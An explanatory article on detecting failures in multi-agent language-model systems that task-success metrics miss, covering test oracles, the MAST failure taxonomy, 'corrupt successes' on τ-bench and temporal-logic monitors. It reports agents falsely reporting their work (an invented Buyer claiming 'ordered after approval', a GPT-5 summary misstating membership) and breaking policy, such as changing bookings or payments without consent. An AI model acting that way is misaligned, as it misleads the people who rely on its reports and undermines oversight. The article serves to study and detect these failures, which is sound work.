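# Detecting multi-agent failures that task-success metrics cannot see

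## What does a task-success metric see, and what is a test oracle?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. At each step, the model takes in new information, decides what to do, and sends a message or calls a tool, such as a web search, a database query or an order form. The tool's result feeds into the next step. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that work on one task together by exchanging messages or sharing files and databases. One agent may plan the work while another searches for information and a third makes a purchase.

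A team of agents can deliver what the user asked for and still go wrong along the way. An agent may break a rule, drop a requirement, ignore another agent's message or report something false, and anyone who looks only at the result will miss it. Since the 1970s, software testers have worked on the related problem of deciding whether a program has behaved correctly when nobody has the right answer to compare it with. Most attempts to check agents' interactions automatically start from their methods.

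Any such check needs a log, which records the messages, tool calls and tool results of one run in order. Papers also call it a trace, a trajectory or a transcript. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) record their logs with OpenTelemetry, a framework for tracing what software does. Each operation, such as a call to the model or to a tool, becomes an entry with a name, a start time, an end time and further details.

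A system's topology is the pattern of who sends messages to whom. In a chain, each agent receives messages only from the one before it. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others. The topology affects what can go wrong. In a chain, for example, if one agent leaves out a fact, later agents won't have it unless they can look it up elsewhere.

### How evaluators score success

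Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. A booking agent may end a run by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A task-success metric is a score that depends only on the final answer or the final state.

The simplest metric compares the agent's answer with a known one, which works for questions such as what a company's revenue was in a given quarter. For agents that write software, evaluators run unit tests, short programs that each check one piece of behaviour. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects, passes a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. When an agent's job is to change records, evaluators compare the final state of the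 database with the state it should have reached.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used benchmark on database comparison. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent has to serve this customer with the company's tools while following its written policy. The score of a run is

r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct actions would have produced. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the required information. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and asks how much money each option would save. The agent passes if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle, and if the figures 54.04 and 41.64 appear somewhere in its messages. Yao and colleagues wrote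 the customers' instructions so that only one final database can be right, which lets a plain comparison replace slow and noisy human judgment.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on the design of agent benchmarks, points out that many different sequences of actions can be correct as long as they lead to the target state. This is a good reason to score only the end state, since a grader that required particular steps would fail agents that found another good way to reach it. But a single yes-or-no check on the end state does not assess any of the steps the agent took. τ-bench supports extra checks on actions and communication, but in most tasks they do not count towards the main score.

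Yao and colleagues acknowledged that a score of 1 might be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful run. The agent might violate the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, and the database would look the same as if the customer had confirmed.

### An invented purchase

The following example is invented. A company wants 40 laptops with disk encryption for at most 50,000 euros, and a reviewer has to approve the purchase before the order goes out. It gives the job to four agents called Planner, Searcher, Buyer and Reviewer. The log has five events:

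1. Planner tells Searcher all the requirements.
2. Searcher tells Buyer "Model A, 1,200 euros each" and omits encryption.
3. Buyer places the order for 48,000 euros.
4. Reviewer approves.
5. Buyer reports "ordered after approval".

The grader checks only that the team ordered 40 laptops within budget. Forty laptops at 1,200 euros each cost 48,000 euros, so the run passes. The run also contains three hidden failures, which are failures in a run that the task-success metric scores as a success.

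**A lost requirement.** The disk encryption requirement is lost between events 1 and 2, and Buyer orders without knowing about it. The log doesn't show whether Model A has encryption. If it does, the company was lucky. A stricter grader could check Model A's specifications and catch an unsuitable laptop, but it would still pass a run where the laptop happened to have encryption. The same team might lose the requirement again on the next purchase.

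Buyer placed the order (event 3) before Reviewer approved it (event 4). A grader that looked for an order and an approval at the end would find both, even though a refusal would have come too late to prevent the order.

Buyer's closing message reports the opposite of what happened, so a manager who reads only this message will believe that the control worked. The message is at the end of the log, where a grader could easily read it, but the grader would need events 3 and 4 to see that it is false.

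### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether observed behaviour is acceptable. The term appears to date from work William Howden published in 1978. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the idea with a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. If a tester enters 1900 and the function returns "false", the tester can judge the result only by knowing that 1900 was not a leap year, and the rule for that is easy to find. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Testers call this the oracle problem.

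Elaine Weyuker's "On Testing Non-testable Programs" (1982) describes an extreme form of this problem, since people write some programs to find answers they don't already know. One workaround Weyuker discusses is to write a second program for the same job, possibly a simpler and slower one, and compare the two outputs.

The problem is worse with agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes correctness in agent systems as often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same request can lead to different acceptable responses on different runs, and what counts as acceptable can depend on who is asking. In the laptop purchase, Searcher might have proposed a cheaper model or asked Planner a question. Nobody could list every good log in advance to compare with the actual one.

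*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), the standard survey of the subject, defines an oracle as a function that takes a sequence of test activities and returns true or false, though it may return no verdict for some sequences. The activities are the stimuli that the system receives and the observations that testers make of it. An observation can be an output, a database state or the timing of an event. The definition does not restrict an oracle to the last item in the sequence.

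To say how an oracle can err, Barr and colleagues compare D with an imaginary oracle G that always gives the right answer. For a sequence a,

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that everything it accepts really is acceptable;
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that it accepts everything that is acceptable.

The laptop grader is not sound, because it accepts a run with three failures in it. It is also not complete, because it would fail a run in which Reviewer refused the purchase and Buyer correctly ordered nothing. Flagging an acceptable run is a false alarm, and a check's false alarm rate is the share of acceptable runs that it flags.

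False alarms occur in real benchmarks too. Anthropic reports that τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, scored its model Opus 4.5 as failing a flight-booking task after the model found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected solution. An airline might object to the use of the loophole, so G is a simplification that depends on somebody deciding what counts as acceptable.

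Howden's 2008 paper describes how to interpret a pass from an incomplete check. A "necessity oracle" tests a condition that every correct result must meet. If the condition fails, the result is invalid. If it holds, the verdict is "unknown", because a wrong result may meet the condition too. For example, when a program merges two sorted files, the merged file must be as long as the two originals together. A wrong length proves a fault, but the right length does not prove that the records are in order. For a purchase that Reviewer approves, 40 laptops within budget is a condition of this kind, so the verdict on the laptop run should have been "unknown".

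### Four kinds of oracle

Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 and sorted them by where the oracle gets its information. Of these, 317 cover specified oracles, 245 cover derived oracles and 76 cover implicit oracles. The remaining 56 cover cases where no automatic oracle is available and a person must judge.

A specified oracle compares behaviour with a specification, an explicit statement of what the system must or must not do. A specification can include temporal rules, which govern the order of events. A monitor is a program that reads a log during or after a run and reports violated rules. Given the rule "no order before approval", it would flag event 3 of the laptop purchase. Barr and colleagues note that often no formal specification exists, and where one does, it tends to be abstract, so somebody must connect its terms to what the program actually did. For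 the laptops, somebody must define which tool call counts as an order and which message counts as an approval.

A derived oracle takes its information from other material, such as documentation, an earlier version of the system, records of past runs or a second implementation. Barr and colleagues also include metamorphic relations in this category. These must hold between the results of two or more related runs, whatever the right answer is. If the logs of earlier purchases show that Searcher always passed the encryption requirement on to Buyer, a derived oracle could flag event 2 as a departure. Past behaviour is an unreliable standard, though, because if Searcher had always dropped the requirement, the same oracle would not have flagged event 2.

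Implicit oracles use knowledge that applies to nearly every program, for example that a crash is almost always an error, or that two processes should not wait for each other forever. They require no knowledge of the task. They find nothing in the laptop log because no agent crashed or got stuck.

The remaining option is human judgment. A purchasing officer who read all five events would probably notice the early order and the false report at once, and find the lost requirement by comparing events 1 and 2. But reading logs takes effort, and a busy team of agents produces logs far longer than five lines. Barr and colleagues review ways to reduce that effort, mostly by giving people fewer, shorter and more recognisable cases to read.

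Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes an oracle for software or acts as one, and compared the oracles' sources of authority with the classes in the 2015 survey. One source, the model's own knowledge with no outside reference, matched none of those classes. A model judge, a language model that decides whether a log contains a failure, may rely on this knowledge or on a written rule in its instructions, and its verdict can look the same either way. Mughal and Bilal suggest asking what one would point to in defending the verdict. For the early order, one could point to the approval rule and to the positions of events 3 and 4.

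### An oracle that reads only the end

A task-success metric is a test oracle because it decides whether a run was acceptable. Chen (2026) makes this point explicitly about τ-bench in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*. τ-bench's scoring function compares the final database with the expected one and checks what the agent said for required strings. Such an oracle differs from others in how little of the log it uses.

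Suppose a metric m depends on a log a only through its end, so that m(a) = g(end(a)) for some function g. Then any two logs with the same end get the same score. If we swap events 3 and 4 in the laptop log, Reviewer approves before Buyer orders, and the closing report is true. The end is unchanged: 40 laptops, 48,000 euros, an approval on file and the words "ordered after approval". So no choice of g can fail the original log for ordering before approval and pass the corrected one.

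The argument doesn't always hold, because an end state sometimes preserves part of the history. If the company's database stores the times of the order and the approval, a check on the final database could detect that the order came before the approval. Evaluators can design environments to keep such records. This helps less with the lost requirement, because a purchasing database wouldn't normally record what Searcher left out of a message to Buyer.

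*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of problem reports about agent software, also concludes that an oracle for agents cannot rely solely on the final response, especially where errors are silent or the agent fabricates statements. It proposes oracles that check whether the recorded run supports what an agent claims to have done. Buyer's report would fail this check. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), the oracle needed depends on the claim being made, so an evaluator who wants to make claims about an agent's path needs an oracle that is sensitive to the steps.

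A monitor that reads the whole log depends on the log being accurate. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, adds to the usual definition of an oracle the requirement that the evidence correspond to the run being assessed. τ-bench's logs can violate this requirement. Its scoring code works out the expected database by replaying the reference solution in the same environment that the agent used, and the replayed actions can end up in the record of the run. Chen cites a public audit of 2,334 archived airline runs, in which 1,523 records had reference actions attached at the end, so a monitor reading them would have judged the agent on steps it never took. In 58 records, the full reference sequence appeared although the agent had called no tools.

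The same replay distorted scores in Chen's own experiments. The scoring code resets the database and does not restore it. This does not affect τ-bench's internal score, because the code captures the agent's final database before the reset. But Chen's software scored each run again after the session had ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself. Over 4,320 runs, it recorded a success rate of 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded tool calls on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5% and a different agent ranked first.

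Chen attributes such errors to evaluators treating the scoring function as the definition of success and therefore never testing it. The remedy comes from software testing, where engineers plant faults on purpose to see whether their tests detect them. Chen planted seven classes of fault in three scoring systems, in 63 combinations, and a set of eight checks detected 56 of them. None of the checks detected faults that made the scoring code too lenient in matching numbers.

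## What can go wrong in a run that completes its task, and how often does it?

Agents can complete a task and still violate a required procedure, report something false, fail to pass information to each other correctly, or depart from the intended division of work. These failures show up in different parts of the log, so a check that finds one kind may miss another.

A required procedure is a step or a prohibition that applies whatever the result. Buyer broke one by ordering the laptops before Reviewer approved them. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found a similar breach in τ-bench's airline tasks. The model Mistral-Large-3 changed a booking's destination from one New York airport to another, and the run got the full score even though the airline's policy forbids changes of destination.

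A false report such as "ordered after approval" would mislead a manager who relied on it. Software other than a language model can also produce false reports. Before the main experiment in *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026), two agents tried out the apparatus for 65.5 hours and exposed more than a dozen cases in which a success signal referred to the wrong object. One simulation exited normally after a fatal input error. A program for setting up databases would have supplied the wrong database while reporting that verification had succeeded. The remedy was a standing rule to judge success by what was produced. That rule would not expose Buyer's false report, because that report is about the order of events.

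Information can get lost between agents, as the encryption requirement did between Planner and Buyer. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) describes a team in which one agent knew the required username format but didn't tell the supervising agent, which didn't ask. The logins failed repeatedly, and so did the task. In the laptop purchase, nothing revealed that the requirement had been lost.

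The division of work fails when an agent takes over another's job or skips its own. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents playing the chief executive, programmer, reviewer and other roles. Cemri and colleagues saw its chief product officer end discussions without the chief executive's consent. They rewrote the instructions so that only the senior agent could close a discussion, and sharpened the reviewer's instructions. ChatDev's success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, or three more tasks. In the laptop purchase, Buyer would have failed this way if it had written the approval itself. The early order comes close to that, because an approval that arrives after the purchase leaves Reviewer with nothing to decide.

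### The MAST taxonomy

Cemri and colleagues also produced a catalogue of what goes wrong in multi-agent systems, called MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy). Six experts read 150 logs from five systems and, without a fixed list of failures, described whatever went wrong until they found nothing new in further logs. The logs averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. Three annotators then labelled 15 of the logs, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. In the final rounds, their agreement was 0.88 out of 1 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

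The list has 14 failure modes in three groups. OpenAI's o1 model then used it to judge 1,642 logs from seven systems that wrote software, solved mathematics problems or did general assistant work. Most of these systems ran on GPT-4 or Claude models from 2023 to 2025.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent violates a stated requirement | 11.8% |
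| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent behaves like a different one | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats finished work | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
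| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what it was told | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
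| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but misses the error | 9.1% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they show how the failures divide among the modes, not how many runs contained each one. The 0.85% share for information withholding may be too low. A fact can also go missing because an agent ignored a message or lost part of its context, and Cemri and colleagues warn that these causes look alike on the surface. An omission is also harder to spot in 15,000 lines than a repeated step. In the laptop log, nobody could tell whether Searcher withheld the encryption requirement or had lost it from its context.

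The early order fits the MAST failure mode "disobeying the task specification". Buyer's false report has no obvious place in MAST. The closest mode is incorrect verification, although Buyer didn't verify anything. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists other failures with no counterpart in MAST, which occur in teams whose agents belong to different owners and keep their information private. In one of them, an agent has a capability that the rest of the team never discovers. Three MAST modes (loss of history, conversation reset and step repetition) depend on a shared process and don't arise when each agent holds its own context.

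Cemri and colleagues developed MAST to explain why the systems they tested failed so often, at rates between 41% and 86.7%. They define a failure as a run that misses its task's objectives, so MAST does not by itself measure hidden failures. But its failure modes describe behaviour, so a judge can also look for them in successful runs.

Cemri and colleagues tried this on ChatDev and MetaGPT, which both imitate a software company, without telling the judge which runs had succeeded. The judge found incorrect verification in 20% of ChatDev's successful runs and 25% of its failed ones. Adding the rates for all 14 failure modes gives an average of 1.0 per successful ChatDev run and 1.35 per failed run. For MetaGPT, the averages are 1.1 and 1.3.

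Cemri and colleagues also infer that some failure modes are "fatal", such as information withholding, which appeared only in failed runs. The sample is too small to support this inference. The reported percentages are consistent with 10 successful and 20 failed runs of ChatDev, and 12 successful and 18 failed runs of MetaGPT, so the "5%" of failed ChatDev runs with withheld information would be a single run.

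A larger comparison concerns one agent working alone. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 logs of an agent that looks for the causes of faults in computer infrastructure. The agent ran on Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 or GPT-OSS-120B. Incorrect verification here mostly meant that the agent declared success without checking the evidence. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies MAST to the same three models, gives its frequency in successful and failed runs:

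| Model | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 14% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 43% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 94% |

Sebin and colleagues call this mode the strongest predictor of failure and later describe it as a flaw from which agents can recover. Both descriptions fit the numbers, because agents that skip the check fail more often, but a substantial share of successful runs also skip it. The 50% for GPT-OSS-120B probably rests on few runs, since this model found only 12.4% of the causes on average.

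Step repetition, by contrast, was more common in Gemini-3-Flash's successful runs (71%) than in its failed ones (59%). Engineers looking for a fault often query the same measurement several times to see whether a service is stabilizing, and an agent that does the same is not making a mistake.

### Errors in debates that end with the right answer

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined successful runs by teams of agents that debated questions. In the first round, usually three, five or seven agents answered a question independently and stated their confidence. In later rounds, each agent read the others' answers and explanations and could revise its own. A standard debate ended when all agents agreed. If they had not agreed after at most five rounds, a moderator chose the final answer. The agents ran on open-weight models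 ranging from LLaMA-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B.

Pitre and colleagues derived a taxonomy of errors from 3,211 debates that ended wrongly, using language models for most of the sorting. Its six broad categories are reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery (whether the group corrects its mistakes), coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. Two narrower labels were especially common in failed debates: premature consensus, where the agents settle on an answer too early, and persistent wrong framing, where they keep a mistaken view of the question even after a correction.

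For comparison, Pitre and colleagues sampled 500 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with the correct answer. GPT-5.4-nano listed the errors in each log and quoted evidence for them, without seeing the reference answer or the outcome. It found at least one error in 91.2% of these debates and an average of 2.4 errors per debate. The next table shows the share of debates with each type of error.

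| Type of error | Failed debates | Successful debates | Times as common in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 60% | 8% | 7.5 |
| Coordination (all types) | 53% | 14% | 3.6 |
| Premature consensus | 71% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Recovery (all types) | 94% | 37% | 2.6 |
| Consensus (all types) | 93% | 51% | 1.8 |
| Reasoning (all types) | 35% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Tools and evidence (all types) | 38% | 39% | 1.0 |

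Pitre and colleagues conclude that the key difference is whether agents recover from their mistakes, not whether they make them. Part of this follows from the definitions. A debate that ends with a wrong answer after several rounds has necessarily failed to correct something, so a high rate of recovery errors is expected among failures. The gap in persistent wrong framing, from 8% to 60%, is more informative, but it too is partly expected, because a wrong view that lasts to the end usually produces a wrong answer.

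The equal rates of reasoning errors are less reliable than they look, because the model received different instructions for failed and successful debates. It had to summarise what had gone wrong in the failed debates, but list any error it could support with evidence in the successful ones, which brought in more minor errors. Communication errors therefore appear in 34.6% of successful debates and only 18.4% of failed ones. Because of this difference in instructions, Pitre and colleagues interpret only the large gaps. If the instructions for successful debates also inflated their count of reasoning errors, these errors may be more common in failed debates.

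The 91.2% figure excludes debates in which all the agents agreed in the first round, so the share among all correct debates could be much lower. A standard debate goes to a second round only if the agents disagreed in the first, and on a question with one right answer, this means at least one of them was wrong. The human annotators checked the labels on failed debates, so the labels' error rate on successful ones is unknown.

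Many of the 2.4 errors per debate are not hidden failures, because debates are meant to let agents correct their mistakes. An agent might misread a question in round one, for example, and correct itself in round two. Premature consensus, found in a fifth of the successful debates, is a better candidate for a hidden failure, since those groups reached the right answer without checking it properly.

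### Corrupt success in customer service

τ-bench permits a more exact test, since a judge can compare the agent's conduct with the written policy and with what the tools returned. With only one agent, it can reveal broken procedures and false reports but says little about teamwork. Cao and colleagues call a run a corrupt success if it reaches the correct final state through violations. To find such runs, they compare what the agent read, what it said and what it did.

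Suppose a customer wants to move a flight from 5 to 7 March. The fare was 200 dollars, and the policy sets a fee of 50 dollars for this change. Each of the four consistency checks would catch a different mistake:

- Policy compliance compares the policy with the agent's actions. The agent fails if it changes the booking without a confirmation that the policy requires.
- Policy faithfulness compares the policy with what the agent says about it. The agent fails if it tells the customer that changes are free.
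- Execution consistency compares the agent's claims with its tool calls. The agent fails if it says that it has changed the booking and never called the tool.
- Data faithfulness compares the tools' results with what the agent says about them. The agent fails if it gives the old fare as 150 dollars.

Two further checks ask whether the agent respected the customer's explicit wishes and whether it answered every direct question. The gated score multiplies τ-bench's own score U by the results of all six:

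U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf,

where the four consistency checks come first, in the order of the list above, and every factor is 0 or 1. A single violation anywhere in the run therefore turns a success into a failure.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, all released in 2025, with GPT-4.1 simulating the customer. Each model attempted every task four times. GPT-5 also served as the judge, using the policy, the reference solution and the full transcript. The last two columns below show the share of tasks each model completed in all four attempts, before and after gating.

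| Model and domain | Success | Gated success | Corrupt share of successes | Four out of four | Four out of four, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Kimi, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
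| Mistral, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, and no model completed more than 24% of the tasks cleanly all four times. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi 0.68 to 0.61 on the ordinary score but lost 0.16 to 0.27 on the gated score.

In one of the GPT-5 runs, a customer with a delayed flight claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up the account, which listed a regular membership. It then handed the case to a human colleague with a summary that began "Gold member". τ-bench's scoring required only that the agent look up the account and leave the database unchanged, so the run passed. The colleague would have had good reason to trust the summary and grant benefits the customer was not entitled to.

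Kimi booked the right flights for another customer but gave one flight's departure time as 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 23:00. It also switched the payment from a certificate to a gift card without asking. The database still ended up exactly as the reference solution required.

In the airline tasks, GPT-5 most often acted against the policy (35.1% of its violations), Kimi most often misstated the policy (47.8%), and Mistral most often got data wrong (28.4%). For example, Mistral quoted a total of 282 dollars when the tools' figures implied 542.

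GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of the other two models, which is the weakest point of the design. If it misreads a policy clause when serving a customer, it may misread the same clause when judging and miss the violation. Cao and colleagues checked the judge by reading all 131 airline runs that it had labelled as corrupt successes. They confirmed 93.8% of the labels for GPT-5's runs, 94.4% for Kimi's and 95.2% for Mistral's, so the judge raised few false alarms. But because the check covered only flagged runs, it can't show how many violations the judge missed, or whether it missed more in GPT-5's runs. GPT-5's 27% could therefore be too low, and its lead over the other two models too large.

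Some of the benchmark's successes were accidents. In one task, a customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent refused, offered a new booking and asked for confirmation. The simulated customer agreed, but put the marker that ends the session in the same message, so the agent never got a turn to make the booking. The run passed because the scoring code expected an unchanged database. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the run would have failed. Cao and colleagues' check recorded a broken promise by the agent, although the simulator caused it. The agent had made a real mistake earlier in the run, when it transferred the customer to a human colleague against her explicit wishes.

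Such cases were few, and removing them would still leave the corrupt shares well above zero. A bigger limitation, which Cao and colleagues acknowledge, is that the gate ignores severity. It fails a run for leaving one question unanswered just as it does for charging a customer 209 dollars after agreeing on 69. The 27 to 78% is therefore the share of successes with at least one violation of any size, and the share with a serious one must be lower.

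### Does the route matter if the result is right?

The company got its 40 laptops and stayed within budget, so there is some reason to think that what happened along the way doesn't matter. Many departures from an expected route are harmless. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, repeated steps more often when it succeeded than when it failed.

The same behaviour can succeed in one run and fail in another. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, groups whose first-round majority was right ended with the right answer about nine times out of ten, while groups whose majority was wrong corrected themselves only about one time in three. Going along with the majority produces a success in the first case and usually a failure in the second, so the score for a single debate doesn't show whether the group checked its answer or was lucky with its first majority. The laptop team is in the same position if Model A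 happens to have disk encryption.

Clean runs don't repeat reliably either. GPT-5 attempted each airline task four times. It completed 68% of the tasks without any violation at least once, but only 18% all four times.

The score also leaves out people who did not set the task, or measures only part of what happens to those who did. The passenger who expects to leave at 5 p.m. will wait six hours at the airport. The airline may pay Gold compensation to a regular-tier customer because staff believed the agent's summary. Neither outcome changes the database at the moment of scoring.

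In other cases the objection is based on a wrong description of the task. The company asked for 40 laptops and for approval before the order, so Buyer left part of the task undone by ordering first.

### When a deviation is too small to count

The objection holds when nobody required a particular route, nobody relies on what the agents said about the route they took, and the same behaviour would work as well next time. This suggests counting a deviation as a hidden failure if it breaks a requirement that the task's owner set and would not waive after learning of the breach, or if it could lead a person or another agent into a wrong decision under conditions that can be expected to arise in the task.

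The early order meets the first condition, and Buyer's report meets the second. The lost encryption requirement also meets the second, because Buyer chooses what to order and other models may lack encryption. Suppose Searcher had also left out the budget. Forty laptops at 1,200 euros each are within the budget, so the omission would make no difference if Buyer could order only Model A at that price. It would count if Buyer could substitute another model when Model A was out of stock.

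By the same standard, a repeated query during troubleshooting doesn't count, and neither does a mistake that an agent corrects before anyone acts on it. One of the judge's false alarms in Cao and colleagues' study was over an agent's use of "forfeited" instead of the policy's "non-refundable", which would mislead nobody. Kimi's statement that basic economy tickets cannot be modified is a harder case, because the policy allows upgrades to a higher cabin. The omission matters only to a customer who would have paid for the upgrade, but the agent usually can't know whether it is serving one, so the omission should count.

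Sebin and colleagues propose sorting deviations differently, by comparing successful runs with failed ones, and recommend ignoring flaws common to both. This helps an engineer who wants to raise the success rate, but it is the wrong way to look for hidden failures. Whether they count a flaw as "fatal" depends on the task-success metric, so a false report that never affects the score would count as harmless however many people it misled.

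Whether a deviation counts is separate from how severe it is. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by operational risk instead of using their all-or-nothing gate. An airline could fail any run in which the agent charged a customer without consent, and report the rate of unanswered questions separately. Combining the two into one score would let an agent make up for an unauthorised charge by answering every question.

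## Which rules can be checked against the log of a single run?

A monitor can check a log against any rule once someone has specified which recorded events the rule's terms refer to. The few rules that implicit oracles use apply to almost every task, so nobody has to rewrite them for each one.

### Checks that suit any task

A crash appears in the log as an error or as a run that stops without a final report. A malformed call names a tool that doesn't exist, leaves out a required argument or puts text where the tool expects a number. A program can find malformed calls by comparing each call with the tool's description.

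Malformed messages can be frequent enough to distort results. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 models as agents that bargain on a person's behalf. The agents had to write every turn in a fixed format and got one retry after a mistake. gpt-oss-20b needed 1.3 retries per run, while no other model needed more than 0.19. Liu notes that this may have lowered gpt-oss-20b's score.

Empty or malformed replies can also start an endless loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that searched the source code of 6,549 agent projects for such loops and reported 74 potential cases. One planner requests a plan from its model until it gets a usable one, with no cap on retries, so repeated malformed plans will keep the program running and increase the bill. A monitor that has only the log can count repeated calls and stop the run at a limit. Choosing the limit takes some guesswork,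 because some repetition is useful, as in troubleshooting.

In a deadlock, agents wait for each other. If Buyer waits for an approval from Reviewer, and Reviewer waits for an order form from Buyer, neither sends anything and the log stops growing. If the log records who is waiting for whom, a monitor can look for a cycle in those records. Without them, the monitor can only detect that the log has stopped growing, which also happens when a tool is slow.

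### Rules about the sequence of events

Buyer's early order breaks a rule about sequence. To write such a rule precisely, we first label the events. In the laptop log, the label "order" is true of event 3 only, and "approval" is true of event 4 only. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced for computer programs in 1977, combines labels like these with operators about time:

- □p ("always p") is true if p holds now and at every later event.
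- ◇p ("eventually p") is true if p holds now or at some later event.
- ◆p ("once in the past p") is true if p holds now or held at some earlier event.

The choice of operator matters. The formula □(order → ◇approval) requires an approval at some point after each order, and the laptop log satisfies it, since Reviewer approves at event 4. The company wanted every order to be preceded by its approval:

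□(order → ◆approval).

The arrow means "if ... then", so an event that isn't an order satisfies the condition automatically.

| Event | Order? | Approval so far? | order → ◆approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner sends the requirements | no | no | holds |
| 2. Searcher proposes Model A | no | no | holds |
| 3. Buyer places the order | yes | no | **fails** |
| 4. Reviewer approves | no | yes | holds |
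| 5. Buyer reports | no | yes | holds |

The monitor keeps one yes-or-no value, "approval so far", which becomes true at the first approval and stays true. With this value, it doesn't have to reread the log at each event. At event 3 the value is still false, so the monitor can raise the alarm before event 4 happens.

With several orders in one log, this rule is too weak. Suppose Reviewer approves order 17, and Buyer then places orders 17 and 18. Both pass, because an approval came before each of them. A variable ties each order to its own approval:

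□∀o (order(o) → ◆approval(o)).

Now order 18 fails. A further variable can name the person, as in ◆approval(Reviewer, o), so that Buyer can't approve its own purchase.

A monitor may not learn the variable's value until after the call. *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against the rules in a manual, identifies the entity a rule applies to from the call's arguments and, when available, its outcome. If a supplier assigns the order number only in its reply, a monitor can't use that number to match the order with an approval before the call goes out, so the company would have to number its purchase requests itself.

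### What "before" means when agents work in parallel

The laptop agents take turns. Suppose instead that they act at the same time. Reviewer sends an approval at 10:00, Buyer orders at 10:01, and the approval reaches Buyer at 10:02. In a log sorted by sending time, the approval comes before the order, so the rule holds even though Buyer ordered without knowing about the approval.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) replaces clock time with causal order. One event precedes another if the same agent did both in that order, if the first is the sending of a message and the second its receipt, or if a chain of such steps connects them. Each agent tracks how many events it has heard about from each agent in the team, directly or through others. It attaches these counts to its messages, and the recipient uses them to update its own. Buyer's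 rule then requires an approval in its causal past, and the 10:01 order violates that rule.

Checking events in causal order can also show that an agent followed its rule. In Bollig's example, one agent tests a program and another, the Committer, decides whether to adopt it. The tests pass, and the Committer adopts the program while a later failure report is still in transit. A monitor that sorted events by sending time would block the adoption, even though the Committer followed its rule given everything it could have known. A team needs that stricter check to keep faulty programs out, but it needs Bollig's causal check to find out which agent misbehaved.

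### Which violations show before the run ends

In 1985, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formally defined two kinds of property, safety and liveness. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, some finite beginning of the run proves the violation, whatever comes afterwards. Events 1 to 3 of the laptop log are such a beginning for the approval rule, because no later event can put an approval before the order. A liveness property, such as "every order eventually gets an approval", requires that something good eventually happens. No finite beginning can refute it, because the good event may still happen.

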